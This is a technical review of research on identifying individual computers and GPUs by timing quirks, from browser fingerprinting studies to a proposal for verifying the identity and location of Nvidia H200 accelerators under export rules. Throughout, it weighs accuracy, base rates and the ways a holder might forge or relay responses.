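The clocks' crystals may not have caused the differences. The researchers say the test took only a few milliseconds. If 50,000 calls took 5 milliseconds, each lasted 100 nanoseconds on average, and a clock running 50 parts per million fast would shorten each call by 0.005 nanoseconds. Even if the calls took a thousand times as long, the difference would be only 5 nanoseconds. Averaging many runs can reveal differences smaller than a clock's tick, but this method relies on exact matches between individual times.

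The operating system may have contributed to these differences. If it converts clock ticks into seconds using its own estimate of the clock's frequency, a small difference in that estimate would change the last digits of every measured time, so two machines would rarely match exactly. Sanchez-Rola and colleagues say the fingerprint can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system, which counts against this explanation. The question matters for security because a number stored in software is much easier to copy than a physical difference.

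### Why the browser results disagree

The browser version was much less successful on the same computers. About 18% matched no more than a third of the others in their group, and about 85% matched no more than two thirds. So for most of the computers, the fingerprint left between a third and two thirds of the group as candidates. The browser version still did better than two methods based on how a computer draws graphics, which gave every computer in a group the same fingerprint.

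The researchers also tested 300 volunteers' own computers through a public website. About 45% matched no other computer, and about 70% matched five or fewer. These computers could differ in processor and operating system, so part of the success probably came from telling different models apart.

Klein and Pinkas (2019) summarise browser-based processor timing less favourably in *From IP ID to Device ID and KASLR Bypass (Extended Version)*, writing that even with 300 devices, at least 20% had multiple matches. They are describing earlier research, and the number of devices suggests that they mean the volunteers' computers. If so, their figure understates the problem, because about 55% of those computers matched at least one other. The share fell to about 20% only when Sanchez-Rola and colleagues added the two graphics methods.

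Laor, Mehanna and colleagues got a worse result when they independently reproduced the browser version on 23 identical desktop computers. Its accuracy was 4.3%, the same as guessing. They reported the test in *DrawnApart*, which presents their own method of timing the graphics chip.

The main reason is probably that browsers had made their clocks less precise to stop web pages from stealing secrets through small timing differences. Chrome has had such protection since July 2018. In the reproduction, every measured time was either zero or five microseconds, apart from randomness that the browser added. Two computers whose functions take 0.4 and 0.5 microseconds are hard to tell apart with such a clock.

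Laor and colleagues measured how often the method picked the right computer, while the 2018 study counted how many other computers each one matched. If a computer matches between a third and two thirds of 22 others, there are about 8 to 16 candidates, including itself, and a random choice among them would be right about 6% to 12% of the time. So even if the 2018 browser results had held up, they would have implied an accuracy not far above 4.3%.

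The reproduction may also have differed in design. According to its description, it used 1,000 runs for each of 50 amounts of random numbers, instead of the original's 50 runs for each of 1,000 amounts. Generating fewer numbers takes less time, so if the 50 amounts were mostly small, the coarse clock would have hidden even more of the timing differences.

Sanchez-Rola and colleagues had suggested ways around coarse browser clocks, such as estimating how much time has passed between two ticks, but hadn't tested them for fingerprinting. The reproduction covered only the browser version, so it did not test their native result.

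### Raspberry Pis with one crystal each

In *A methodology to identify identical single-board computers based on hardware behavior fingerprinting*, Sánchez Sánchez, Jorquera Valero and colleagues (2022) tried to identify small, cheap computers, using 25 Raspberry Pis, 15 of one model and 10 of another. These boards lack the separate real-time clock found in a PC, so the researchers compared the main processor with the graphics processor on the same chip.

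The researchers fixed the frequencies of the main and graphics processors and reserved one core of the main processor for the test. That core slept for 120 seconds, generated a random number and hashed a fixed piece of text, while the program counted the graphics processor's cycles during each task. In 120 seconds, a graphics processor running at 500 MHz completes 60 billion cycles, so a difference of 1 ppm amounts to 60,000 cycles. A small difference in rate is therefore much easier to detect over the long sleep than during a function that finishes in microseconds.

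The program repeated the three tasks 400 times for each fingerprint, so it spent more than 13 hours sleeping. The researchers grouped the counts into windows of 10 different lengths and calculated the minimum, maximum, mean, median and sum for each task and window length. This gave 150 numbers, which a machine-learning program used to recognise the board.

The researchers took ten fingerprints of each board, six for training and four for testing, restarting it several times and varying the temperature. During validation, the best program assigned 91.9% of the sets of 150 numbers to the right board on average, with results for individual boards ranging from 55% to 100%. The researchers give the base rate as 4%, but the two models are easy to tell apart because they run at different frequencies, so the fairer base rates are 6.7% for the model with 15 boards and 10% for the model with 10.

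A fingerprint contains many such sets, so the researchers accepted a board if at least half of the fingerprint's sets pointed to it. Under this rule, they identified every board correctly in the test. The margin was small for the worst board, whose typical cycle count after the sleep was almost identical to another board's. The researchers expect larger collections of boards to need more kinds of measurement.

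To see what made the method work, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues tried versions of earlier methods on the boards.

| What the program measured | Average share assigned correctly | Effect of a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Short functions on the main processor, based on the 2018 method | 19.8% or 27.5%, depending on the learning method | Identification had already failed |
| Short functions on each core separately | 69.4% | Identification failed |
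| Graphics operations, timed by each core | 89.6% | Identification failed |
| Graphics cycles during tasks on a reserved core | 91.9% | Identification still worked |

Restarting a board probably changed how the operating system divided work among the cores. The two methods that failed after a restart therefore depended on the software's current state as well as the hardware. Reserving a core and keeping the frequencies constant solved the problem.

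The poor result for the 2018 method isn't a fair test of the original, which needed a second clock that the boards don't have. (Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues also describe the original browser version as having identified more than 80% of the computers. This appears to be a misreading of the 85% that matched no more than two thirds of their group.)

Temperature changes did not seem to affect identification. Adding the temperature to the 150 numbers raised the average from 91.9% to 93.5%, perhaps because each board responds differently to heat. But if some boards always sat in warmer places, the program could have learned their positions instead.

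The physical cause of the differences is uncertain here too. Both processors get their frequency from the same crystal, through separate multiplying circuits. A fast crystal should speed up both equally, leaving the number of graphics cycles per sleep unchanged. The differences may have arisen because a time server was correcting the clock that ended the sleep. The sleep would then last 120 true seconds, and the cycle count would vary with the crystal's error.

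### Honest machines and altered measurements

Neither study shows how well its fingerprints withstand deception by the computer's holder. Sanchez-Rola and colleagues considered browsers' built-in defences but did not test tampering by users, such as changing the processor's speed. They say the only reliable way to disrupt the method is to add noise to the clock. A holder who controls the operating system can do that, and browsers have since done something similar.

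Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues assume that a legitimate administrator still controls the board and can run the test, even if the board is malicious. They leave attacks on their learning program to future work.

Their design is obviously vulnerable to forgery, because the board performs the same three tasks every time and sends the cycle counts to a server. An impostor with a recording of a genuine board's counts could send those instead, perhaps slightly altered so they don't look copied. Encrypting the connection wouldn't prevent this, because the impostor is at one end of it. The researchers considered running the test in a protected area of the processor, but the Raspberry Pi only simulates one.

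### Servers in commercial data centres

*Everywhere All at Once* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) fingerprinted servers in three data centres of Google Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs on shared machines. Its first method reads the processor's time counter, which starts at zero when the server boots and rises at a fixed rate. Dividing the count by the counter's frequency gives the time since booting, and so the boot time. The boot time, rounded to the nearest second and combined with the processor model, identified which of 800 running programs shared a server, scoring 0.9999 out of 1 on average. A restart erases this fingerprint, because it depends on when the server started rather than how its chip was made. Small errors in the assumed frequency also make the calculated boot time drift, so about 10% of fingerprints would expire within two days. The second method is for virtual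 machines, which hide the server's boot time but reveal the counter's measured frequency. This is closer to a fingerprint of the hardware, but it scored only 0.66, with 48% of its matches correct. Linux rounds the frequency to the nearest kilohertz, or 0.5 ppm for a 2 GHz counter, and several servers often had the same value. *Bit of a Close Talker* (2025) reports that time-counter readings also work as server fingerprints on Microsoft Azure, though its simpler test assumed that programs sharing data were likely to be on the same server.

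## DrawnApart: graphics chips told apart from a web page

A web page can time a computer's graphics chip (GPU) as well as its main processor, because browsers use the GPU to draw. In *Hardware Fingerprinting Using HTML5*, Nakibly, Shelef and Yudilevich (2015) tried to measure a GPU's clock skew this way, against the main processor's clock.

A script can't read the GPU's clock, so the researchers had a page draw complicated 3D scenes and counted the frames the GPU finished in five seconds, timed by the main processor's clock. A GPU whose clock runs fast should finish slightly more frames. The scenes had to be demanding because most screens show at most 60 frames a second, and every GPU that reaches this limit would finish the same 300 frames.

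The researchers tested 130 desktops and laptops. Repeated frame counts on the same computer nearly always agreed to within 5 frames. When they sorted the counts into groups 5 frames wide, the most demanding scene gave 5.14 bits of information, though much of that probably came from telling different GPU models apart. They also tested nine desktops with the same Nvidia card and software. The counts ranged from 177 to 249 and stayed consistent in repeated tests. Six of the 36 possible pairs were within 5 frames of each other, too close to separate reliably.

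Clock skew can't explain such large differences. A clock that runs 100 ppm fast would add 0.02 frames to a count of 200, but the fastest of the nine computers drew 41% more frames than the slowest. Nakibly and colleagues concluded that identical GPUs must differ in other ways too, but didn't find out how. The browser and the graphics driver also affect the count. The researchers therefore called their work an initial experiment that pointed to a possible method.

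### One slow unit at a time

DrawnApart, which Laor and colleagues presented in 2022, measures parts of the GPU separately. A GPU has many *execution units* that calculate side by side, roughly comparable to Nvidia's streaming multiprocessors. One common Intel graphics chip has 24. A web page can't choose a unit or time it directly, but WebGL, a standard for 3D graphics in browsers, lets the page run a small program for each point it draws. DrawnApart uses these programs as follows:

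1. The page asks the GPU to draw several points at once. The graphics software shares the points out among the units, mostly in the same order every time, so a given point tends to go to the same unit.
2. The program for each point checks the point's number. If it is the number the page has chosen, the program does a long calculation before it places the point. Otherwise it returns a fixed position immediately.
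3. The page times the whole drawing, which ends only when the slowest unit has finished.
4. The page chooses another point and repeats the drawing.

Suppose the long calculation takes 20.0 ms on one unit and 20.3 ms on another, while all the other units finish within 0.1 ms. The first drawing then takes about 20.0 ms and the second about 20.3 ms, so each total measures the speed of one unit. The series of times is called a *trace*. In one example, Laor and colleagues drew 16 points and slowed each one 11 times, which gave a trace of 176 measurements.

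With quicker drawings, the page can slow every possible combination of points, which means 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations for ten points. This version also measures how much the units delay one another when several need the same circuits, such as the few that Intel's chips have for trigonometry.

The GPU works independently of the main processor, so the page can't time a drawing by reading the clock before and after requesting it. The researchers tried three timers. The *onscreen* timer waits for the browser to report that the picture is finished. It works in the most browsers, but the browser usually reports at most 60 times a second, so each drawing has to last at least 16 ms and the user notices the computer slowing down. The *offscreen* timer draws a hidden picture and requests it as a file, which forces the GPU to finish first. The *GPU* timer has the graphics chip time its own work to the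 microsecond, without the random noise that Chrome adds to its other clocks, but some graphics software doesn't support it.

### Eighty-eight devices in nine groups

Two traces from one GPU always differ a little, because other programs are running and the timers are imprecise. The researchers therefore trained a *random forest*, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to match each new trace to a device. Its accuracy levelled off at about 500 training traces per device.

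The researchers tested 88 devices in nine groups. The computers in each group came from a single order, ran the same system software and stood in one temperature-controlled laboratory. The phones were in Samsung's remote testing service. The table gives the best result for each group.

| Group | Devices | Base rate | Best accuracy | Timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Ivy Bridge PCs | 10 | 10.0% | 93.0% | Onscreen |
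| Intel Haswell PCs | 23 | 4.3% | 63.7% | Offscreen |
| Intel Coffee Lake PCs | 15 | 6.7% | 55.5% | Offscreen |
| PCs with Nvidia GTX 1650 cards | 10 | 10.0% | 95.8% | GPU |
| Apple Mac minis (M1) | 4 | 25.0% | 73.1% | GPU |
| Samsung Galaxy S8 and S8+ | 6 | 16.7% | 36.7% | Onscreen |
| Samsung Galaxy S9 and S9+ | 6 | 16.7% | 54.3% | Onscreen |
| Samsung Galaxy S10e, S10 and S10+ | 8 | 12.5% | 54.1% | Onscreen |
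| Samsung Galaxy S20 and S20 Ultra | 6 | 16.7% | 92.7% | Onscreen |

Every result is well above its base rate. The Haswell PCs show the largest gain, with 63.7% accuracy, almost 15 times that of guessing. The Galaxy S8 phones reach only 2.2 times the accuracy of guessing. Each group of phones mixes versions of a model, such as the S10e and the S10+, so part of the phones' accuracy may come from telling the versions apart.

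These are the best results from several attempts. The onscreen timer was more accurate on the Ivy Bridge PCs, with 93.0% against 36.3% for the offscreen timer, but the offscreen timer was more accurate on the Haswell PCs, with 63.7% against 32.7%. In one comparison on the Ivy Bridge PCs, accuracy also varied with the type of calculation, from 67.1% when the slowed unit rounded numbers to 93.5% when it multiplied them. Laor and colleagues describe the laboratory results as an upper bound, because they could choose the best settings for each type of hardware and train on idle machines for as long as they liked.

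### The chip, the restart and the browser version

To check that the traces depended on the graphics chip, the researchers swapped the hard drives of two Ivy Bridge computers. The random forest still recognised each computer by its processor, which contains the graphics chip. The researchers then put the drives back and swapped the processors, and the identification moved with the processors. In this test of only two machines, the fingerprint stayed with the chip, unlike a clock skew, which moves with a separate crystal.

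Restarts were a bigger problem. When Laor and colleagues trained the program on the Ivy Bridge PCs and then restarted them, its accuracy was only 50.3%. Some computers' fingerprints stayed the same, while others changed a lot, so part of the fingerprint probably depends on the state of the software, as it did in two of the Raspberry Pi tests.

A change of browser version had a similar effect. A program trained on one release of Chrome 80 was about 90% accurate on all the Chrome 80 releases tested but only about 60% accurate on Chrome 81. Training on both versions brought accuracy back to about 90%. When the researchers followed 21 Haswell PCs for 24 days, closing and reopening the browser between measurements, accuracy stayed above the base rate throughout but was lower than in the main test.

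Temperatures between 26.4 and 37 °C made no difference in the laboratory. The researchers did not test higher temperatures, although a busy data-centre GPU can run much hotter, and they did not control the chips' voltage.

Laor and colleagues attribute the differences between identical GPUs' traces to manufacturing, but the exact mechanism is unknown. WebGL experts they consulted suggested that the chips might differ in power consumption or response to temperature. The researchers say that testing either idea would require design and manufacturing details that only the makers have. If either idea is right, the holder of an accelerator might be able to change its fingerprint by altering its power supply or cooling.

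### Volunteers' computers

To test DrawnApart under ordinary conditions, the researchers added it to a Chrome extension that volunteers had installed for a study of browser fingerprinting. Between January and July 2021 they collected 370,392 fingerprints from 2,550 devices. The extension took a fingerprint every four hours, recording seven traces in about 12 seconds. It used the offscreen timer and the same calculation on every computer.

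A random forest would have needed retraining for every new volunteer, so the researchers trained a neural network to map each trace to a point, with traces from the same device close together and traces from different devices far apart. To identify a new trace, the program finds the nearest stored point. It can register a new device by storing the points for a few of its traces, without further training.

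When the program had stored only one collection from each device, it identified the right device for 5.44% of later traces, against a base rate of 0.05% for about 2,000 candidates. The right device was among the ten nearest matches 19.95% of the time, against a base rate of 0.51%. With ten stored collections per device, the first choice was right 9.22% of the time.

DrawnApart did about a hundred times better than guessing but was still wrong in almost 95% of cases. Several things changed between the laboratory and the field. The number of candidates rose from at most 23 to about 2,000, while the number of stored traces per device fell from about 500 to seven. An onscreen trace typically takes 8 seconds, so collecting 500 takes more than an hour, far longer than most people stay on a web page. The volunteers' computers also ran other programs, restarted and installed updates, and the researchers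 could not choose the best timer and calculation for each type of GPU. No experiment separates these causes, so nobody can say how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the larger number of devices.

The field results also mix individual identification with model identification. A browser usually tells web pages the name of the computer's GPU, and the 714 devices used to train the network had only 226 different names. A tracker who ignored timing and picked at random among the devices with the right name would be right for about

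226 / 714 = 32%

of the devices. DrawnApart, which ignored the names, was right for 28.9% of traces from the same devices after storing most of their other traces. A score of that size could in principle come entirely from recognising models.

Two other results show that the traces contain information beyond the GPU's model. First, traces from one device were usually closer together than traces from different devices with the same GPU name, though the two sets of distances overlapped. Second, DrawnApart improved FP-Stalker, a program that tracks browsers by ordinary features such as the browser version, screen size and GPU name. For a user who visits a site once a week, adding DrawnApart raised the median tracking time from 17.5 to 28 days. Timing therefore added information that the ordinary features did not contain, but it did not produce a permanent identifier.

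### Drift over 130 days

The journal version, a manuscript dated July 2026, also analyses how the volunteers' fingerprints changed over time. Laor and colleagues compared fingerprints by *cosine similarity*, a score that is 1 when two of the network's outputs point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. Fingerprints from different devices had an average similarity of 0.09. The average similarity between a device's first fingerprint and its later ones declined slightly over more than 130 days but stayed far above 0.09.

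Browser updates also lowered the average similarity only slightly. The effect was smaller than the fall from about 90% to 60% between Chrome 80 and 81, perhaps because the field network was trained on data from many computers with different software.

These averages are encouraging, but they don't show how many devices a verifier would still recognise after 130 days. That depends on how widely the similarities vary around the average and on how similar devices of the same model are to each other. The figure of 0.09 covers different devices in general. An accelerator check would need a comparison with other accelerators of the registered model.

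### Catching a false GPU name

The journal version also tests DrawnApart as a defence against attackers who imitate someone else's browser. Some websites skip the second login step, such as a code sent to the user's phone, when they recognise the browser. An attacker who lures a user to a fake login page can copy the password and the browser's ordinary fingerprint, including its GPU name, and present them to the real site.

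Laor and colleagues propose that the site also collect a timing trace and check whether it fits the GPU name. The site stores a fingerprint for each name, averaged over many computers with that GPU name. If a visitor's trace is similar enough to the average for the claimed name, the site skips the second step. Otherwise, or if the site has no record of the name, the visitor has to complete it.

The researchers simulated spoofing attempts by comparing the volunteers' traces with the wrong GPU names, and did not carry out real attacks. When they set the required similarity high enough to detect 99% of these attempts, 19.4% of honest visitors could skip the second step. That share fell to 9.0% when they raised the detection rate to 99.9%.

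For comparison, a site that ignored the traces and let a random 1% of all visitors skip the second step would also stop 99% of attackers, but only 1% of honest visitors would benefit. DrawnApart raises that share to 19.4%, but about four in five honest visitors still fail the test. This is a minor problem for a website, because these visitors just enter a code. An export office that got the same result would have to investigate four in five honest data centres or repeat the test until they passed.

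The test checks a claim about the type of graphics system and can't confirm that the visitor is using the victim's own computer. An attacker whose GPU has the same name as the victim's would be compared with the right average and pass as often as an honest visitor. Laor and colleagues argue that even attackers with identical hardware can't reliably escape detection, because traces from different devices with the same GPU name remain distinguishable. But the proposed test doesn't use that difference, because it never compares a visitor's trace with the victim's earlier traces.

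The GPU name also describes software, such as the driver and the graphics interface. When the researchers trained the network to recognise only the GPU model instead of the full name, the share of honest visitors who could skip fell from 19.4% to 11.1%. The test still used the full names, which put this version at a disadvantage. It is still unclear how much of the 19.4% comes from the chip and how much from the software.

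All these results assume that the attacker can't supply a suitable trace and has to send one from their own computer. The researchers suggest enforcing this with a challenge, in which the site chooses the calculation that the slowed units perform. If the calculation is a sequence of up to *L* operations chosen from *M* types, the number of possible challenges is

*C* = *M* + *M*² + … + *M*ᴸ.

Each challenge is a sequence of one to five operations chosen from ten types, which gives 111,110 possible challenges. Recording a trace for each would take about 31 hours at one trace a second.

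Laor and colleagues did not test this. Every visit in the experiment used the same calculation, and they acknowledge that an attacker could record a trace and replay it. The number of challenges is also a weak measure of security, because many sequences may produce such similar traces that one recording works for all of them. Needing 31 hours may deter someone who has only a few minutes on a victim's computer, but a data-centre owner could easily spend that long recording an accelerator's responses before selling it.

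### Races for a lock

DrawnApart has to infer the behaviour of individual units from the time a whole drawing takes. Newer browser interfaces let a page run general calculations on the GPU, using memory that the units share. In their 2022 paper, Laor and colleagues used an early version of such an interface to make the units compete for a *lock*, a marker in shared memory that only one unit can hold at a time, and recorded the order in which the units acquired it.

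This order identified the ten Ivy Bridge PCs with 98% accuracy and took 150 ms to collect, compared with about 8 seconds for the onscreen trace. The method needs no clock, so making the browser's clock less precise doesn't affect it. Google had disabled the interface in Chrome in 2020, so the researchers had to switch it back on for the test.

WebGPU, which replaced that interface, is now available in the main browsers. Laor and Oren (2025) adapted the race to WebGPU in *Poster: LockedApart*. Each GPU thread that acquires the lock increments a shared counter and records its place in the order. They tested LockedApart on six PCs with GTX 1650 cards, using 256 threads, and on four Galaxy S23 phones, using ten threads and ten repetitions.

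On the PCs, LockedApart was 16 times as fast as DrawnApart and 1.5 times as accurate in Chrome, or 1.2 times in the Brave browser. On the phones it was 310 times as fast and 1.8 times as accurate. DrawnApart took about 16 seconds per trace on the phones, so Laor and Oren could collect only 62 of its traces before their sessions ran out, compared with 750 for LockedApart. The difference in training data may explain part of the gain in accuracy.

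Laor and Oren call these results preliminary, and the accuracy was modest. They plot it on a chart whose scale ends at 60%. Guessing would be right 16.7% of the time for the PCs and 25% for the phones. LockedApart reached at most about 60% in Chrome, and DrawnApart reached at most about 40%, although in 2022 DrawnApart had identified 70.0% to 95.8% of traces from PCs with the same card. The poster doesn't explain the difference. Possible causes include later browser and driver versions and different settings.

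*AtomicIncrement*, the method introduced in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting*, also uses the way a GPU schedules its work.

A larger field study shows that a distinctive fingerprint may still be unreliable because it can change between tests. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *What Browsers Do in the Shaders*, ran short WebGPU tests in volunteers' browsers and obtained 1,095 complete records after removing duplicates. Every record had a different signature when timing was included. Without timing, the results of the same calculations fell into only 16 groups. Of 80 browsers tested again, only 57 produced exactly the same signature every time. The volunteers had many different kinds of device, and the study did not test whether WebGPU could tell identical devices apart.

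### Making the traces less useful

DrawnApart works only if the GPU draws points in parallel, the graphics software assigns them to units in a predictable order, and the page can measure how long the drawing takes. Laor and colleagues considered ways to block each of these conditions.

A browser could restrict each page to one unit or draw everything with the main processor, but either would make 3D graphics very slow. Blocking WebGL would disrupt sites such as Google Maps. Assigning points to units at random would inconvenience users least and would hide which unit produced which time, but the set of times would still contain some information about the GPU.

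Less precise clocks give only partial protection. Chrome already adds up to 100 microseconds of random noise to its time readings. When the researchers simulated more noise on the Haswell traces, accuracy fell from 63.5% to 37.6% at 300 microseconds, and then only to 31.3% at 1,100 microseconds, still seven times the base rate. In the journal version, the researchers also suggest that browsers could detect and interfere with scripts that repeatedly run and time nearly identical GPU tasks.

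These defences are meant to stop a website from recognising a user, not to help a holder pass off one accelerator as another. A holder who controls the driver could assign work at random or add noise to the timing, but the registered accelerator would then fail its own check. To pass with a substitute, the holder would have to reproduce the registered chip's pattern, and none of the DrawnApart or LockedApart experiments tested whether this is possible.

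## Nvidia H200 chips identified by the order of racing threads

Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz introduced AtomicIncrement, a simpler relative of LockedApart's race for a lock, in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting*. Many GPU threads try to add 1 to a shared counter at once. The addition is *atomic*, meaning the hardware finishes reading and raising the counter for one thread before it starts on the next, so no two threads read the same value. The value each thread reads is its position in the order, starting from 0. If threads A, B, C and D read 1, 3, 0 and 2, then C came first and B last, and the list (1, 3, 0, 2) is the fingerprint.

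Hohentanner and colleagues trained a program that picked the right device out of 500 with 70% accuracy, compared with 0.2% for random guessing. They also analysed more than 2 million fingerprints and found that accuracy stayed stable under various device conditions. DrawnApart's first choice was right for 5% to 9% of traces from about 2,000 volunteers' computers, but the two pools are too different for a fair comparison. If the 500 devices included many GPU models, some of the 70% accuracy came from telling models apart, which would not help identify individual chips in a data centre where they are all the same model.

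Tee and Happel adapted the race to data-centre GPUs and tested it on 24 Nvidia H200 chips. Their short paper appeared in May 2026, for a workshop on technical AI governance at the machine-learning conference ICML, and they call the result a proof of concept.

### A fingerprint in place of a key

Tee and Happel want to replace the chip's stored key because the chip's owner might extract it. They cite two laboratory tools that might do this: the focused ion beam, which can cut into a chip's circuits, and the laser scanning microscope. Their scheme instead identifies the chip by the order of its racing threads.

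The verifier's challenge is a *seed*, a number that changes the course of the race. At registration, someone the verifier trusts runs the race on each chip with many random seeds and stores the resulting fingerprints. At each later check, a trusted server sends the chip an unused seed from that set, times the reply and compares the fingerprint with the stored one.

The supply of seeds has to last for the chip's working life. One check a day for five years needs about 1,800 seeds. Tee and Happel's race takes about 2.9 seconds, and in their test they registered eight runs per seed. At that rate, registration would take

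1,800 × 8 × 2.9 s ≈ 41,800 s,

or nearly 12 hours of each chip's time before its sale.

A holder can't prepare for every possible seed, because there are about 4.3 billion 32-bit numbers and running the race once for each would take one chip almost 400 years. But if the list of registered seeds leaked, the holder could record the chip's answers to all 1,800 in about an hour and a half. The scheme doesn't need a secret on the chip, but the verifier has to protect a large secret file.

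### One thread from each block

Tee and Happel changed AtomicIncrement to make the differences between chips stand out from the noise. In simplified form, their program works as follows:

1. It warms up the GPU.
2. In each round, the seed selects one thread in every streaming multiprocessor (SM). Only that thread takes part, so an SM's own threads don't compete with each other.
3. Each selected thread waits for a delay that also comes from the seed and varies between SMs and between rounds.
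4. The thread adds 1 to the shared counter and stores the value it read.
5. At regular intervals, the program synchronises the whole GPU, which Tee and Happel say perturbs the results further.

The fingerprint is the complete list of stored values from all the SMs, of which an H200 has 132.

Tee and Happel developed the program by trial and error, because Nvidia does not publish enough about its chips for them to design it from a known mechanism. One plausible mechanism is that requests take longer to reach the counter from some SMs than from others, by amounts that differ between chips. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) reports such differences between two chips of the same model.

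If that is right, the seeded delays create close races whose winners differ from chip to chip. Suppose SM A waits 100 clock ticks and SM B waits 103. On one chip, A's request takes 40 ticks to reach the counter and B's takes 36, so B arrives at tick 139, just before A at tick 140. On another chip, the requests take 38 and 37 ticks, so A arrives at tick 138, before B at tick 140. A different seed changes the delays, which creates close races between other pairs of SMs.

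Tee and Happel compare two fingerprints by their L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding values. For example, (1, 3, 0, 2) is 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 away from (1, 2, 0, 3) and 2 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 8 away from (3, 0, 2, 1). The method needs no machine learning, so anyone can see why it matched a fingerprint to one chip over another.

### Twenty-four rented chips

Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s through vast.ai, a cloud provider, and ran the race ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, which gave 480 fingerprints. For each chip and seed, they treated eight runs as registered and the other two as new measurements. They assigned each new fingerprint to the chip with the closest registered fingerprint for the same seed, and combined the results over the possible splits.

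| Fingerprints used for each check | Re-identification accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| The better match of two runs | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

The base rate is 1 in 24, or 4.2%. All the chips are the same model, so none of this accuracy can come from telling models apart, as it could with the devices of DrawnApart's volunteers. Most fingerprints from one chip were much closer to each other than to any other chip's, but occasionally a run produced a very different one. Taking the better of two runs helps because both are rarely bad.

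The confidence intervals are about as wide as 480 and 240 independent trials would give, but the trials were not independent because they came from only 24 chips. If 12% of all H200s gave unreliable fingerprints, a random sample of 24 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time, so the 100% result can't rule out a problem of that size. Tee and Happel don't report whether they tuned the program on the same chips they tested. If they did, its accuracy on new chips may be lower.

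Matching a fingerprint to the closest registered chip is also easier than checking a location. There is always a closest match, even when the fingerprint comes from an unregistered chip. To reject a substitute, the verifier needs a maximum distance, which must be large enough to allow for the genuine chip's occasional bad run. Tee and Happel don't propose such a limit, so their experiment gives no false match rate. Accepting the better of two runs would also give an impostor two attempts.

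Those two runs should use different seeds. If the server sent the same seed twice, a decoy could forward the first request to the real chip abroad, return the answer late, and then reuse it to reply to the second request on time. A verifier that scored only the better reply would accept the decoy.

In a separate test, Tee and Happel ran 8 GPUs with 16 seeds each. Fingerprints from different seeds were clearly farther apart than those from the same seed. An old fingerprint therefore shouldn't pass as the response to a new seed, at least among those 16. DrawnApart had proposed varying the calculation in the same way but hadn't tested it.

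### A move hidden in the running time

The time limit has to allow for variation in the race's running time, which at 2.9 seconds is far longer than a signal's travel time. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues calculate in *5G CATS* (2026) that, over optical fibre, each millisecond between the fastest honest response and the limit lets the chip be another 100 km away. If the verifier allows 1% for variation, or 29 ms, the chip could be 2,900 km away. Over a link faster than fibre, it could be up to 4,350 km away.

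Ordinary changes in the GPU's clock could use up most of that 1%. If the whole run speeds up and slows down with the compute clock, one step from 2,000 to 1,985 MHz lengthens it by about 22 ms, equivalent to 2,200 km. Tee and Happel give the running time only as about 2.9 seconds and don't report how much it varied.

Random variation is the lesser problem, because the verifier can repeat the check. In a single run, a distant chip may respond as quickly as a slow local one, but over many runs it will be late too often. Rajaraman and colleagues simulated this for their own scheme, which puts a 5G radio and a cryptographic circuit into the GPU's package. They estimated that a chip could be 260 km away without a single exchange revealing it. When they flagged any chip that was late at least 9 times in 1,000 exchanges, they caught all 20 simulated chips relaying over 100 km of fibre, after a median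 of 374 exchanges. With Tee and Happel's race, 374 runs would take 18 minutes of the chip's time and use 374 seeds.

Repetition doesn't help if the holder can make every run faster than the verifier believes possible. Tee and Happel mention overclocking and rewriting the program more efficiently. A signal's round trip between Singapore and Shanghai takes at least 38 ms in fibre, so a program that ran 1.3% faster would save enough time to hide a move from one city to the other. The holder would have to save that time without changing the order of the race. Cutting the delays would change it, but raising all the chip's clocks together might not. SAGE also needed a program that nobody could speed up, but its purpose was to detect altered code on a GPU, so a few per cent of lost time didn't also mean thousands of kilometres of uncertainty about the chip's location.

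A shorter race would reduce the problem in proportion. On the phones that Laor and Oren tested, a LockedApart trace took about 50 ms, and 1% of that corresponds to only 50 km. But LockedApart was right at most about 60% of the time among six PCs, and Tee and Happel repeat the race over many rounds because repetition makes the fingerprint clearer. The verifier could perhaps keep each race short and still get a clear fingerprint by splitting the 2.9 seconds into 100 races, each with its own seed and time limit. A 1% allowance would then hide 29 km in each exchange, and the verifier would build the fingerprint from all 100. Nobody has tested whether such short races remain recognisable, and network jitter would still add to every exchange.

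Another solution is to measure distance and identity separately, as Alpay and Alpay (2026) do in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. Their fingerprint is a map of how long each SM takes to read from different parts of memory. To locate a rented computer with an Nvidia B200 GPU, they measured the delay to one of its open ports from 169 internet probes around the world. After discarding one faulty probe, they placed the computer within 44 km of the data centre where it was supposed to be. They then bound the fingerprint and location records together with a cryptographic hash, which they argue stops a proxy from answering in the GPU's place.

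The hash shows that nobody altered the records afterwards, but it can't show that one machine produced both. The probes timed the host's network connection and never reached the GPU. A dishonest provider could leave a small computer in the approved data centre to answer the probes and forward the memory test to a GPU in another country. Tee and Happel's design avoids this problem by timing the fingerprint itself, but this makes its distance estimate much less precise. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that their guarantee is not tamper-proof and describe it as a check for cooperative hosts.

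### Restarts, heat and more chips

The ten runs for one chip and one seed take a total of 29 seconds of computing, but a registered fingerprint has to last for years. Tee and Happel say further work must establish whether the fingerprints survive transport, power cycling, ageing and changes in temperature. If they don't, a verifier might model the changes or register each chip under several conditions, which would multiply the 12-hour registration time.

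Restarts are the most obvious worry, since they spoiled two of the Raspberry Pi methods and cut DrawnApart's accuracy to 50%. They could also affect the race because of the H200's memory layout. On the H200 that Alpay and Alpay tested, the cache shared by the SMs was in two halves, with 66 SMs close to each, and reading from the far half took about 31 clock cycles longer. If the driver put the shared counter in the other half after a restart, the SMs that had been close to it would now be far away, and the order of the race could change completely. Testing whether the counter moves is easy. A verifier might keep the counter at a fixed place in memory, or register the chip once for each half.

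If the race depends on these reading times, heat and load may not affect it much. Alpay and Alpay kept an RTX 5090, a consumer card, under full load for six hours and measured its map of reading times once a minute. Every map had a correlation above 0.999 with the first. They tested only one card, which was not an H200, and ran it continuously, so the test doesn't show whether the map changes after a restart.

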